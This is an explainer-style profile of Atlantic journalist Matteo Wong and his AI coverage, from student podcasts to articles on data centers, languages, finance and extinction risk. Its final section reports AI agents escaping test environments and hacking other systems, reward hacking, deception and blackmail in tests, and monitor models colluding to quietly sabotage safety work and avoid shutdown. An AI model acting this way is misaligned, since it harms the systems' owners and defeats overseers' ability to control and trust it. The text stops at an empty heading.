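# Matteo Wong: career and AI coverage at The Atlantic

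## How did Matteo Wong come to cover AI at The Atlantic?

Matteo Wong is a staff writer at The Atlantic, where he covers artificial intelligence (AI). He joined the magazine as an assistant editor in June 2022, soon after graduating from Harvard University, and had become a staff writer by May 2024. He writes about the companies that build AI systems, the data centers that run them, and the debate over whether the technology could end in catastrophe.

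The Atlantic is an American magazine that covers politics, culture, business, technology and science. Ralph Waldo Emerson and others founded it in Boston in 1857 as The Atlantic Monthly, a literary and cultural magazine. It is now based in Washington, D.C., and had a circulation of about 1.1 million in 2024. Jeffrey Goldberg is its editor in chief, and Laurene Powell Jobs's company, the Emerson Collective, owns it.

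Wong has worked at The Atlantic as both an editor and a writer. Magazine editors commission articles, revise them and see them through to publication, and assistant editor and associate editor are junior editing ranks. Staff writers mainly report and write. The roles overlap in practice, since Wong was still an assistant editor when he wrote the 2022 article on chess that shows his early interest in AI.

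| Date | Post or work |
|---|---|
| March–April 2021 | Co-hosts the podcast "Under Review" as a chair of The Harvard Crimson's magazine |
| December 2021 | Hosts the podcast "The Annex" |
| June 2022 | Joins The Atlantic as an assistant editor |
| September 2022 | Writes "Chess Is Just Poker Now" |
| Between June 2022 and May 2024 | Becomes an associate editor (exact date not public) |
| By May 2024 | Becomes a staff writer covering AI |
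| May 2026 | Receives an ASME NEXT Award for journalists under 30 |

### Harvard and The Harvard Crimson

Wong earned a humanities degree at Harvard. A short biography in The Harvard Crimson (2021), from his last year as a student, gives his concentration (Harvard's word for a major) as History and Literature with a focus in Ethnic Studies. Little in his student record relates more closely to AI than the biography's description of him as "an enormous science fiction fan".

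Wong's senior thesis at Harvard, *Up the Stairs to the Basement Workshop*, was about an Asian American arts and activist group in New York between 1970 and 1986 and how its members kept it going. He was one of four History and Literature students to win a Thomas T. Hoopes Prize that year, according to Harvard's *Class of 2022*, a list of the program's 46 theses. The thesis also won the Barbara Miller Solomon Prize and the senior thesis prize in Ethnicity, Migration, Rights.

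Most of his journalism in those years went into The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, and its magazine, Fifteen Minutes. He started as a writer, became associate magazine editor and ended as magazine chair, the top post at Fifteen Minutes. He shared that post with a fellow student, Olivia Oldham. The 2021 biography calls him "co-chair", and *Under Review*, The Harvard Crimson's page for one of his podcasts, lists both of them as Magazine Chair.

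"Under Review" was a five-part series about what Wong and Oldham called the Harvard diversity review. They used the term for what they saw as the university leaders' habit of responding to controversies over race by appointing a committee or hiring consultants to study the problem and recommend changes. The Black Lives Matter protests of summer 2020 had drawn attention to the habit, but the reports went back decades, and some of the older ones read as though little had changed. The hosts asked, "How can an institution with so much history have so little memory?"

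*Under Review Ep. 1*, which Maisonneuve, Oldham and Wong released on March 27, 2021, began with an incident of police violence against a Black undergraduate in April 2018 and followed the review committee that resulted. In the next episode, they went back to a 1980 report on race relations at Harvard College and asked why the people running the university's recent surveys of campus climate seemed to have forgotten it. In an episode on a presidential task force, they took up the harder problem of how to tell whether a diversity review had succeeded. The last two episodes compared two reviews of the Harvard University Police Department, one by consultants the university had hired and the other by activists who wanted the department abolished. The Harvard Crimson released the final episode on April 24.

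The reporting for the series drew on interviews with dozens of students, activists and experts, and on a comparison of forty years of committee reports with one another and with what happened afterwards. A team of student producers worked on it with the two hosts.

Wong alone hosted *The Annex*, which was about Radcliffe College. Radcliffe began as a small institute nicknamed "The Harvard Annex" and was Harvard's women's college for many decades. In 2020 the university changed the name of the college's successor from the Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study to the Harvard Radcliffe Institute. Hundreds of alumnae accused Harvard of erasing women's contributions with the change. Wong used the dispute to explore who has the power to write a university's history and why women are so often missing from it.

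The three episodes cover more than a century, from the college's beginnings to the 2020 dispute. They include what Wong calls the "non-merger merger", a set of agreements in the 1970s that promised women equal educational opportunities but did not fully provide them. The two schools did not fully merge until 1999. Wong drew on dozens of interviews with alumnae, professors, and others. The episodes were long for student work. Audible (2021) lists the middle one at 46 minutes, with a release date of December 16, 2021.

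His other student pieces were more varied. *Matteo N. Wong*, The Harvard Crimson's index of his work, lists "A Form of Hesitation", an essay on how Asian Americans express racial grief and outrage, and a feature on married and engaged couples in the class of 2022. It also lists an end-of-year issue about fifteen places around Harvard. The magazine had usually picked fifteen people, but the editors chose places because students had just returned to campus.

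In this work, none of which is about computing, Wong practiced checking an institution's account of itself by consulting old documents and the people it affected. That kind of reporting carries over to other subjects. It may have helped him get the job at The Atlantic, but that is a guess.

### A general post on the science desk

*The Atlantic hires Wong as assistant editor* (Ahmed, 2022) announced Wong's appointment to the magazine's science, technology and health team. It appeared on June 17, 2022, on a trade site that tracks job moves in business journalism. The team covered AI along with medicine, biology and many other subjects, and Ahmed does not mention a specialty for Wong.

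The notice covers his three Crimson posts and his recent graduation. Neither it nor his Crimson biography mentions internships or work for other publications. He may have done some, since short notices like this one leave things out, but the public record shows no job between the student newspaper and The Atlantic.

### "Chess Is Just Poker Now"

Three months later Wong published an article about AI, prompted by a cheating scandal in chess. In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, the five-time world champion, lost to Hans Niemann, a rising American teenager, and withdrew from the tournament. Later that month Carlsen resigned another game against Niemann after a single move, then openly accused him of cheating. Niemann denied cheating in face-to-face games. In early October the website Chess.com concluded in a 72-page report that he had "likely cheated" in more than 100 online games, but its investigators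 had no "concrete statistical evidence" either way about his face-to-face games.

Wong wrote about why cheating had become so easy and did not take up the question of guilt. The reason is the chess engine, a program that looks ahead through possible moves, scores each resulting position and recommends the move with the best score. In an October 2022 radio interview, Marketplace's *Are computers ruining chess?*, Wong sketched the history of these engines for the host, Kai Ryssdal. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer in a research lab that weighed about 3,000 pounds. Over the next ten years or so, hardware and software improved until an engine on an ordinary desktop computer could beat the best players in the world.

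A cheater therefore needs a way to get a machine's advice to the board, but the machine need not be sophisticated. Wong mentioned vibrating devices, such as electronic shoe inserts, as one idea circulating at the time. Some of the people he interviewed thought a strong player wouldn't even need to be told the exact move. A simple signal at the right time might be enough, because a grandmaster who knows that a position contains something special can often find it.

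Much of the argument about Niemann depended on a unit called the centipawn, which is one hundredth of the value of a pawn. Analysts use it to measure how far a player's moves fall short of an engine's. If the engine scores a position at 0.80 pawns in White's favor with the best move, and at 0.55 after the move White chose, that move loses 25 centipawns. A player's average loss per move gives a single figure for the game, and the lower it is, the more closely the player matched the engine.

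The figure did not settle the dispute. Strong players have low averages anyway, and simple positions, in which the best move is obvious, lower them further. The average also does not reveal the kind of cheating Wong described, in which a player gets help at only one or two critical points. If an engine saves a player from two errors of 60 centipawns each over 40 moves, his average falls by just 3, although those two moves may have decided the game.

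Ryssdal did not press Wong for a verdict. Wong said people had gone back and forth over whether Niemann played too much like a computer, and added, "I don't have the expertise to weigh in there." He said he played a little chess, was "not that good", and had not experimented much with the engines he was writing about.

The article is about how chess engines have affected players who don't cheat. *Is Professional Chess Becoming More Like Poker?*, a post on the technology news site Slashdot, reproduces much of its argument. Wong wrote that once anyone could get the best move from a computer, top players had to spend their time memorizing its recommendations, which made chess somewhat like a spelling bee. His main source was Wesley So, then ranked fifth in the world, who told him by email that the thrill used to be in solving strategic problems creatively, not in seeing "who has the better memorization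 plan".

Then, in 2017, Google introduced a different sort of engine, AlphaZero, which relied on a neural network, a program that adjusts itself in response to examples or results. It learned by playing against itself, without human games to study, and Wong told Marketplace that it took four hours to become stronger than the best existing chess software. It trained on thousands of Google's specialized chips, so its speed reflects computing power as much as the method. Its style surprised people. Carlsen said that he felt "inspired" on first seeing it play, and many coaches were pleased to have new ideas to study.

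Wong gave a hopeful and a gloomy reading of this. In the hopeful reading, engines have helped amateurs improve and shown experts previously unknown parts of the game, so creativity has changed form but survived. In the gloomy one, if the machine sets the standard and people can only copy it, it is hard to say what they are creating. This was the view of So, who complained that engines were encouraging players to "play like mechanical bots".

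The title's reference to poker comes from this second reading. Two grandmasters who have studied with the same engines gain little from playing moves they both know. One of them can instead choose an odd or even slightly worse move, hoping that the opponent has not prepared for it and will make a mistake. This relies on human weakness and resembles bluffing more than calculation. The comparison is limited because poker players hide their cards while chess players can see every piece, but a chess player can still hide how much he has memorized.

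Ryssdal asked whether all this had taken the romance out of chess, as he thought statistics had done to baseball. Wong answered, "I don't think entirely," but Ryssdal sided with the pessimists.

### From one article to a full-time subject

"Chess Is Just Poker Now" shows that Wong was writing about AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. That release brought a rush of public interest in generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or other material from patterns in large amounts of data. The chess engines in Wong's article are not generative AI. One article about a scandal in the news also did not make AI his beat, meaning a subject that a journalist covers continuously. As an assistant editor on a science and technology desk, he could easily have moved on to something else.

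In June 2023, Wong published "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", about warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, and by then he was covering the AI industry itself. At some point he was also promoted from assistant editor to associate editor, though no public notice gives the date. By May 2024 he was a staff writer with AI as his beat. The change took about nine months, counting from the chess article to the doomerism piece, or at most about twenty, counting to the new job title, and public sources don't narrow the range further.

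The Atlantic was adding to its AI coverage in the same period. Roush (2023) reported in September 2023 that Karen Hao had joined as a contributing writer on the subject. Hao had an engineering degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had worked as an application engineer at a startup and as senior AI editor at MIT Technology Review. She was hired as a specialist, whereas Wong became one after joining the staff. His editors may have moved him to AI to meet the demand that followed ChatGPT, but neither he nor the magazine has publicly explained the decision, and the dates alone don't show whether his editors assigned him the subject or he chose it.

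On May 29, 2024, close to the time of Wong's promotion, The Atlantic announced an agreement with OpenAI, one of the main companies that AI reporters have to cover. According to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), the magazine's articles would appear in OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, and the magazine would help shape how future products present news. The agreement is not evidence about Wong's reporting either way, but his readers would still want to know about it.

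Two years later, on May 19, 2026, Wong was honored at a gala in New York as a winner of the ASME NEXT Awards, which go to five journalists under 30 each year. The awards are given by the American Society of Magazine Editors (ASME), the main professional body for magazine editors in the United States. Under ASME's rules for the 2027 awards, a member of the society must nominate or endorse each candidate, no publication may nominate more than two, and a panel of editors, art directors and photo editors picks the winners. According to ASME (2026), Wong was nominated by Goldberg, the head of his magazine. This is normal for the prize, and the other four winners that year were also backed by editors from their own publications.

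The society gives the award for outstanding early-career work and cited no particular article in its announcement, so the award doesn't show how the society judged his AI coverage specifically. He has continued to cover AI since. In August 2026, he discussed his latest AI reporting as an Atlantic staff writer on *When AI Models Go Rogue*, a segment of WNYC's Brian Lehrer Show.

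## What does Wong's beat cover?

Wong covers AI as a whole. His articles deal with the electricity and water that data centers use, the people AI serves badly, the money behind the AI boom, and the conduct of AI companies. He also writes about warnings of human extinction, as in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). The short descriptions that accompany his work are less specific. WNYC, for instance, described the subject of his August 2026 interview as AI, including "potentially dangerous mistakes some of the biggest companies have made".

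### Data centers and electricity

Wong's main article on data centers, published online as "Inside the Dirty, Dystopian World of AI Data Centers" and in the magazine's April 2026 issue as *Insatiable*, examines how the AI industry's demand for power is affecting energy production in the United States. Computer chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center needs a cooling system as well as power for the chips.

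His leading example is Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. A large new customer can wait years for a full grid connection, but a company can truck in natural gas turbines and start them within months. xAI relied heavily on these turbines at Colossus. They emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 turbines there, and in July the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15.

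The turbines have added to worries about pollution in a mostly Black neighborhood that already had a lot of industry. The existing industry makes any new source of pollution more serious for residents and makes it harder to tell how much of the area's bad air comes from xAI rather than older plants.

Wong contrasts Colossus with a plan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's partial meltdown in 1979 happened in a different reactor. This one ran until 2019 and closed because it was losing money. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy its power for 20 years. A working reactor emits no carbon dioxide and runs day and night, which suits a data center. But restarting one takes years, and few closed reactors are in good enough condition. Gas is dirtier but available now, which matters to companies racing one another.

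In *Here's How the AI Crash Happens* (2025), Wong and fellow *Atlantic* staff writer Charlie Warzel described a group of data centers in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns them, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses them to train and run its models. The site had seven data centers in October 2025, with 23 more on the way. By one estimate, it already needed more than 500 megawatts of power, as much as hundreds of thousands of homes use.

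If the other 23 buildings used power at the same rate, the whole site would need about 2,100 megawatts. The Three Mile Island reactor can supply about 835 megawatts, so restarting it would cover only around two-fifths of the demand from this one site.

### Why water is harder to assess

In "The Truth About AI's Water Use" (2026), Wong treats AI's water use as harder to assess than its electricity use. A meter at the data center records electricity use, and a megawatt-hour is the same amount of energy in Indiana as in Arizona. Assessments of water use depend on what one counts and where the data center is.

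Many large data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, which removes it from the local supply. Other cooling systems use much less water but usually more electricity, and many power plants need water too. A company can therefore cut water use at its own building while raising it at a power plant elsewhere. Harvard researchers Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici argue that cooling and power generation are two separate water problems, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026).

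Generating electricity for data centers can consume much more water than the data centers consume directly. According to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), American data centers directly consume 17 to 19 billion gallons a year. One analysis it cites put the water consumed in generating their electricity at 211 billion gallons in 2023, at least 11 times as much. Two writers could honestly give figures that far apart for the same data centers, depending on which use they count.

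The best-known critic of common claims about AI and water is Andy Masley, who runs a Washington, D.C., organization for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, he accepts that a data center can strain a local water system, as a car factory can, but denies that AI uses enough water to be a special national problem or a reason for ordinary people to feel guilty about using a chatbot.

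Masley argues by comparing data centers with everything else that uses water. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes his estimate that all American data centers used 200 to 250 million gallons of freshwater a day in 2023, roughly 0.2 percent of the about 132 billion gallons the country consumed daily. Most of those data centers were supporting the ordinary internet. Masley puts AI's share at the water footprint of 25,000 Americans, or about 10.5 million gallons a day at his figure of 422 gallons each.

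Masley also found a serious mistake in a bestselling book by Karen Hao, the AI specialist The Atlantic took on in 2023. Hao had written that a planned data center near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. WIRED (2025) reported that the figure appeared to be a thousand times too high because of a misunderstanding about units. A cubic meter holds 1,000 liters, so mislabeling one as the other would produce an error of that size. Hao publicly thanked Masley for pointing out the mistake.

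Masley's national comparison holds up fairly well against less favorable figures. The Water Foundation's estimates of direct and indirect use add up to about 630 million gallons a day, just under 0.5% of his national total. The foundation expects direct use to reach 60 to 110 billion gallons a year by 2030. Even the top of that range is less than 0.25% of what the country consumes now.

National averages can hide local water shortages. The Water Foundation reports that two-thirds of new data center construction since 2022 has been in areas already short of water, and that city water systems supply 97 percent of the water data centers use. If a town has to enlarge its pipes and treatment plants for one new customer, households may have to pay for it. The foundation wants developers to cover those costs and publish their actual and peak water use. Both demands are compatible with Masley's argument,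 since he agrees that individual sites need careful planning.

He makes a similar case about electricity. In a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Bateman and Masley (2026) compared ChatGPT prompts with microwaving a burrito. The comparison is useful to someone worried about their own habits, but less so to someone living beside the turbines in Memphis, because the pollution there depends on the whole site's demand and how xAI meets it.

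### Languages with too little text

Wong was still an associate editor when he published *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages* in April 2024. The article opens with Bonaventure Dossou, a computer scientist whose mother speaks Fon, a language with millions of speakers in Benin and nearby countries. Dossou had learned that a popular AI model called Fon "a fictional language". Wong tried the model and got the same result.

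Wong has reported on what happens to small languages as people increasingly reach the internet through AI. He interviewed researchers who build language software, several of them working on African languages, and their explanation starts with the training data. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it copied from the web. More than half of all websites are in English, and ten of the world's about 7,000 languages account for nearly 90 percent of sites. Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere for AI, told Wong that most of the best models served eight to ten languages well, with "a sharp cliff in performance" after that.

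The text that does exist in smaller languages is often poor or narrow. For years, the main sources for many African languages were Bible translations and missionary websites. A model trained on those may learn religious vocabulary but little about booking a doctor's appointment. Developers also need carefully written examples to make a chatbot helpful and polite, and these are even rarer.

Ife Adebara, a computational linguist, spent years assembling 42 gigabytes of text in 517 African languages, an average of about 81 megabytes per language. It was the largest collection of its kind at the time, but 0.4 percent of the size of the largest public set of English training text.

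The shortage then makes itself worse. Website owners who want more clicks can run their pages through cheap translation software, which performs worst in languages with little text. Researchers had preliminary evidence that web pages in these languages were more likely than English pages to be poor translations of material written to attract clicks. Companies collect those pages to train the next model, which learns the mistakes, and its bad output goes back onto the web.

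Speakers then have a practical reason to switch to a bigger language. AI costs more to run in their own and gives worse answers, and the errors can be bizarre. Translation programs long translated "good morning" in Yoruba as something like "someone has died", because the same phrase can mean either. If young people find English or French easier for schoolwork and forms, they write less in their parents' language, which leaves AI even less text to learn from.

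Wong also reports reasons for hope. Models can carry some of what they learn from one language to another, since all languages have something like subjects and verbs. A model trained on plenty of French can do better in Fon than the small amount of Fon text would suggest. Cohere had released a model covering 101 languages, more than half of them short of text, but building it took 3,000 people in 119 countries. Dossou built a French–Fon translator, partly from proverbs he translated by hand, and used it to talk with his mother, whose corrections improved it. Several of the experts wanted developers to begin by asking speakers what would help them, which might be voice recognition in a local dialect rather than a general chatbot.

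Google Translate supported 133 languages when Wong wrote, and Google added 110 more that June, including Fon. Thousands are still missing, and the problem often starts before anyone collects training text. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* counts more than 6,000 living languages that mainstream devices, operating systems and browsers don't support, and people who can't easily type their language won't produce much text in it.

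The article is weakest on language extinction. Adebara told Wong that without action it could be "a couple of years before many languages go into extinction". Languages usually disappear over generations, as children stop learning them, and schooling, migration and the internet before AI all contribute. Wong shows convincingly that AI works badly in small languages and could add to the pressure on them, but he has no measurement of how much.

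### Money and products

The article on New Carlisle is mostly about finance. Wong and Warzel call the United States an "Nvidia-state", comparing it to a petrostate, a country whose economy depends on oil. Nvidia makes most of the advanced chips for AI and had just become the first company worth $5 trillion. AI-related stocks had accounted for three-quarters of the gains in the S&P 500 index of large American companies since the launch of ChatGPT. By one calculation, AI spending made up 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025.

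That last number is easy to misread because it compares AI spending with total growth. Many of the chips and machines are imported, and economists subtract imports when they calculate a country's output. Growth would not have fallen almost to zero if the spending had stopped, because some of the money would have gone elsewhere.

The crash in the title would begin when AI companies fail to deliver what investors expect. Technology stocks would fall, and hedge funds that bought them with borrowed money would have to sell other assets quickly to repay their debts. Those sales would push down other prices, hurting pension funds, insurers and ordinary savers, including people who had avoided technology stocks. If the losses also brought down the private-equity firms that have invested in data centers, the damage could spread through a large part of the financial system outside ordinary banks.

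Part of the argument has dated. Wong and Warzel wrote that each new model was a smaller improvement than the last, which made it doubtful that companies could spend their way to superintelligence. But models have kept improving. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos, which could find software vulnerabilities at scale, and let only a few companies and governments use it. A crash could still happen, because a very capable product can earn less than its investors paid for it. Wong and Warzel also mention The Atlantic's partnership with OpenAI when discussing a possible sale of OpenAI shares to the public.

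Wong is also skeptical of AI in everyday products. In The Atlantic's AI newsletter in June 2025, Wong (2025) sorted people's experiences of generative AI into brilliant feats, small conveniences and complete failures. He objected that companies use the successes to justify putting AI into search, shopping and social media, where billions of people also get the failures. While he was writing, Google's AI Overview, the AI-generated summary above its search results, gave him the year as 2024. One error doesn't establish how often the tool fails, but it shows that Google had given people looking for facts a tool that could get the year wrong.

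### Anthropic and the White House

In *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, published on January 28, Wong (2026) writes about a company that warns of AI's dangers while building more powerful AI. Anthropic's usual defense is that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have careful developers among the leaders. Wong concludes that the company can't quite bring itself to slow down. It is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic's presence makes its rivals more careful, which may justify staying in the race, or mainly gives them another competitor to beat, which would make the problem worse.

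Within months the government was also pressuring the company. On June 2 the White House ordered agencies to set up a voluntary, classified process for testing the safety of the most advanced models, according to the timeline in *Understanding Anthropic v. the Pentagon*. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, was to run it. Later that month Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. The administration then imposed export restrictions, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user of Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5.

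President Trump began his second term promising to speed up the AI industry and beat China. The Atlantic's *This Is How America Loses the AI Race*, from the same month, calls his administration's approach erratic in practice. The two aims can conflict even under a steadier government, because officials may be afraid to let foreigners use a model strong enough to give their country an advantage.

### Other technology writers at The Atlantic

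Several of Wong's colleagues also cover AI. Alex Reisner investigates the material that companies use to train AI, including writing they took without permission, and has built searchable databases where authors can check whether their books are included. Wong's languages article is also about training text, but it focuses on languages in which companies had hardly any.

Warzel writes more about how technology affects the media, politics and people's state of mind. His August 2025 essay *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event* makes a broad argument about how disorienting the AI boom feels. It draws on Wong's reporting earlier that year among people who expect superintelligence soon. Wong found that politics, the economy and current events hardly mattered to them. Will Oremus, who came from The Washington Post, also covers technology. The boundaries between their beats are loose enough that Wong and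 Warzel could write about a financial crash together, although neither is a finance reporter.

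## How has Wong's writing on catastrophic AI risk changed?

Between 2023 and 2026 Wong wrote three articles for The Atlantic about warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. In June 2023 he treated human extinction as science fiction that suited the companies selling AI. In August 2025 he took the warnings more seriously but thought AI that powerful was still a long way off. In August 2026 he told readers it was past time to start worrying. AI and his evidence both changed a great deal over those three years. He also came to accept an argument he had passed over in 2023, although it did not depend on anything new.

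Editors often write headlines, so the text of the articles is a better guide to Wong's views. The first article appeared as "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". "AI doomer" is an informal, often dismissive name for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The same text also circulated as Wong's *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (2023). The word "decoy" does not appear in the body.

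### The 2023 extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Executives from several AI companies had spent the previous weeks asking governments for limited regulation while their companies invested billions in the technology.

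Wong, who was still an editor at the magazine, argued three days later that the warning worked as an advertisement. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told him that it "makes the product seem more powerful", and an investor who believes a program might end civilization will probably also believe it can make money. Wong thought the warning also protected the companies from blame, since they could tell critics they had begged for rules. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had told Congress in 2018 that he would welcome the right regulation, and Sam Bankman-Fried had asked for clear rules on cryptocurrency months before his firm turned out to be a sham.

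Wong doubted that AI companies wanted rules that would burden them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that government intervention would be critical. Days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if the European Union's AI law was too strict, but he retracted this after a public backlash. Altman and Microsoft favored a new government agency for AI. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, said an agency would take decades to set up, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, expected the industry to make it ineffective.

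Meanwhile, AI was already hurting people. Wong's examples included racist facial recognition, biased medical diagnoses, financial scams and fake pornography of real people. These harms fall mostly on marginalized groups, which makes them easier to ignore than a disaster that would also hurt the privileged. Governments could start immediately by making companies document their training data and by enforcing existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property. Raji said the "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from this kind of work.

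The argument depends heavily on extinction being unrealistic, which is the point Wong defended least. He wrote that there was "no reason to believe" that anything Microsoft or Google offered would end civilization, and he relied on Whittaker, who said newer models had more data and parameters but did not work in a fundamentally different way. That may have been a fair description of the products on sale in 2023, but it isn't evidence against a warning about products that nobody had built yet.

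Wong interviewed two people who took the warning seriously and five critics. One of the two was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who said that with an existential risk, meaning possible extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, "we may have one chance, and that's it". The other was Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. After their comments, Wong quoted Bender asking why people who think AI is so dangerous are still building it. That is a good question for Altman but a weak objection to Hendrycks, whose organization exists to reduce the danger.

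Other critics responded similarly. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued from the history of technology that the people who control a technology usually pose a greater risk than the technology itself.

### Häggström's criticism

A year later, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) examined the quarrel between people who work on AI's present harms and people who work on existential risk in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He belongs mostly to the second group. He wrote that some complaints about distraction come with "conspiracy theories", according to which people raise safety concerns to draw attention away from the real issues. He gave two examples, a post by the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and "Wong, 2023", which is listed in his references as "AI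 Doomerism Is a Decoy".

The criticism is partly fair. Wong did accuse executives of acting in their own interest, and he wrote that their posture "aims to" shield them from criticism. He also quoted Whittaker, without objecting, as saying that a ghost story "is being used to hijack attention" from what regulation should address. Both phrases imply intent. But he also wrote that at least some signatories seemed to believe the warning earnestly, and he noted that Altman had written about the danger before OpenAI existed. Raji's remark about distraction was about the warnings' effect, not their purpose. Wong described companies using a fear that some people sincerely held, which doesn't require a secret plan. A reader who saw only the headline could easily think he was alleging one.

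Häggström cites two preliminary studies that suggest the warnings don't distract people from present harms. One tracked attention and resources for work on present harms after the warnings of spring 2023 and found that both rose over the rest of the year. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about existential risk showed more support for dealing with present harms. Neither study is conclusive, since ChatGPT was drawing attention to every kind of AI problem at the time, but Wong's sources had been too sure that concern about existential risk would crowd out concern about present harms.

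Häggström also rejects "science fiction" as an objection. Someone in 1920 would have said the same about a moon landing in 1969.

### "The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier"

Wong was a staff writer by the time of his second article, published on August 21, 2025, which opens with the people he had mostly argued against two years earlier. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Wong that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Hendrycks gave a similar reason.

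No single event prompted this article. In April, several researchers had published "AI 2027", a long scenario in which AI becomes all-powerful by 2027 and later kills most people with biological weapons. Soares was about to publish a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Wong thought "AI 2027" was meticulous but read like fan fiction. Still, he found long reports full of data harder to dismiss than a one-sentence statement.

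He also had more evidence to discuss. Companies had introduced reasoning models, which work through a hard problem at length before answering, and agents, which can carry out tasks on a computer. A Google DeepMind model had scored high enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In simulated tests designed to bring out bad behavior, models had deceived and blackmailed people. In real use, chatbots seemed to be driving some users into psychosis. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that companies that can't prove a weak system is safe can't expect to do so for a far stronger one.

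Wong also reported the companies' safety measures, including outside testing and precautions that get stricter as models become more capable. Soares compared these to discussing seat belts while driving toward a cliff. Wong thought the underlying problem was perhaps more economic than technical, because competition pushes every company to hurry.

He still did not expect catastrophe soon, writing that there was "a long way to go" before AI could cause one. OpenAI's new GPT-5 could not reliably count the Bs in "blueberry", and two of the people behind "AI 2027" had pushed back their own forecast for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Raji, who also appears in this article, thought an AI system in a hospital or school was dangerous because of its shortcomings, but she now told Wong that today's failures could "blow up into bigger problems tomorrow".

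The phrase "harder to dismiss" appears in the subtitle, and Wong also uses it in the text to describe the concerns behind the doomers' predictions. His main reason for taking those concerns seriously was political. A tiny number of people were shaping an important technology with little public oversight, which would be a problem even if superintelligence never arrived.

### "It May Be Time to Panic About AI"

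The third article came out on August 12, 2026, after several companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments. Brangham and Norris summarize the main incident in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*: OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without being instructed to. Anthropic and Meta reported similar events. Before Wong wrote the article, two OpenAI researchers gave a conference talk showing that their company's incident was more serious than it had first appeared.

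Holmes (2026) reposted the article to a mailing list on internet culture under the subject line *P(doom) rising* and invited other members to offer reassurance. "P(doom)" refers to a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Wong traces the trouble to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts enormous numbers of tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, including cheating. Cheating to earn the score is called reward hacking, and engineers can't simply write in a rule against it. It mattered less when the model was a chatbot taking a test, but models that are good at breaking into computers can do real damage by cheating. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, expected criminals and governments to use groups of agents for advanced attacks within months.

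The companies also couldn't reliably see what their models were doing. People can't review billions of actions, so companies use other AI models as monitors. Alexander Meinke, the head of research at the safety organization Apollo Research, said this would fail if models had learned to care about one another's success. A model asked to help stop reward hacking might then quietly do the job badly. Wong calls this kind of coordinated resistance "speculation", but says it is far better grounded than it was even six months earlier.

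None of this requires a conscious machine. According to Meinke, an agent told to make a billion dollars can't do so if someone shuts it off, so staying on becomes a step toward the goal.

Wong himself wrote, "It is past time to start worrying." He kept some of his suspicion from 2023, noting that OpenAI was expected to sell shares to the public and that a reputation for frighteningly powerful technology might appeal to investors. He also disclosed The Atlantic's agreement with the company. But he now gave more weight to experts he called independent, who told him the incidents were a serious reason for concern.

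The experts he quoted had changed too. Two of the four outside experts, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, work for organizations that warn about AI catastrophe. Meinke's organization also does in its way, and has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. None of the five critics from 2023 appears.

One of them might have objected as Heidy Khlaaf did. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, works at the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), broadcast on September 3, she called talk of rogue machines a distraction. The AI Now Institute's page on the interview quotes her blaming OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices. She also said that crediting the models with intent let the company escape responsibility while making its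 products look powerful. Wong also blames the companies, but he writes that the models "colluded" and were "conspiring", the sort of language she was criticizing. Her explanation is not especially reassuring, however, because if companies neglect basic precautions with systems this capable, the systems are dangerous whether or not they intend anything.

Wong discussed the article on The Brian Lehrer Show on August 17. WNYC's summary of the 41-minute segment does not quote him, so it provides little evidence of his view beyond the article itself.

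### The 2023 argument three years later

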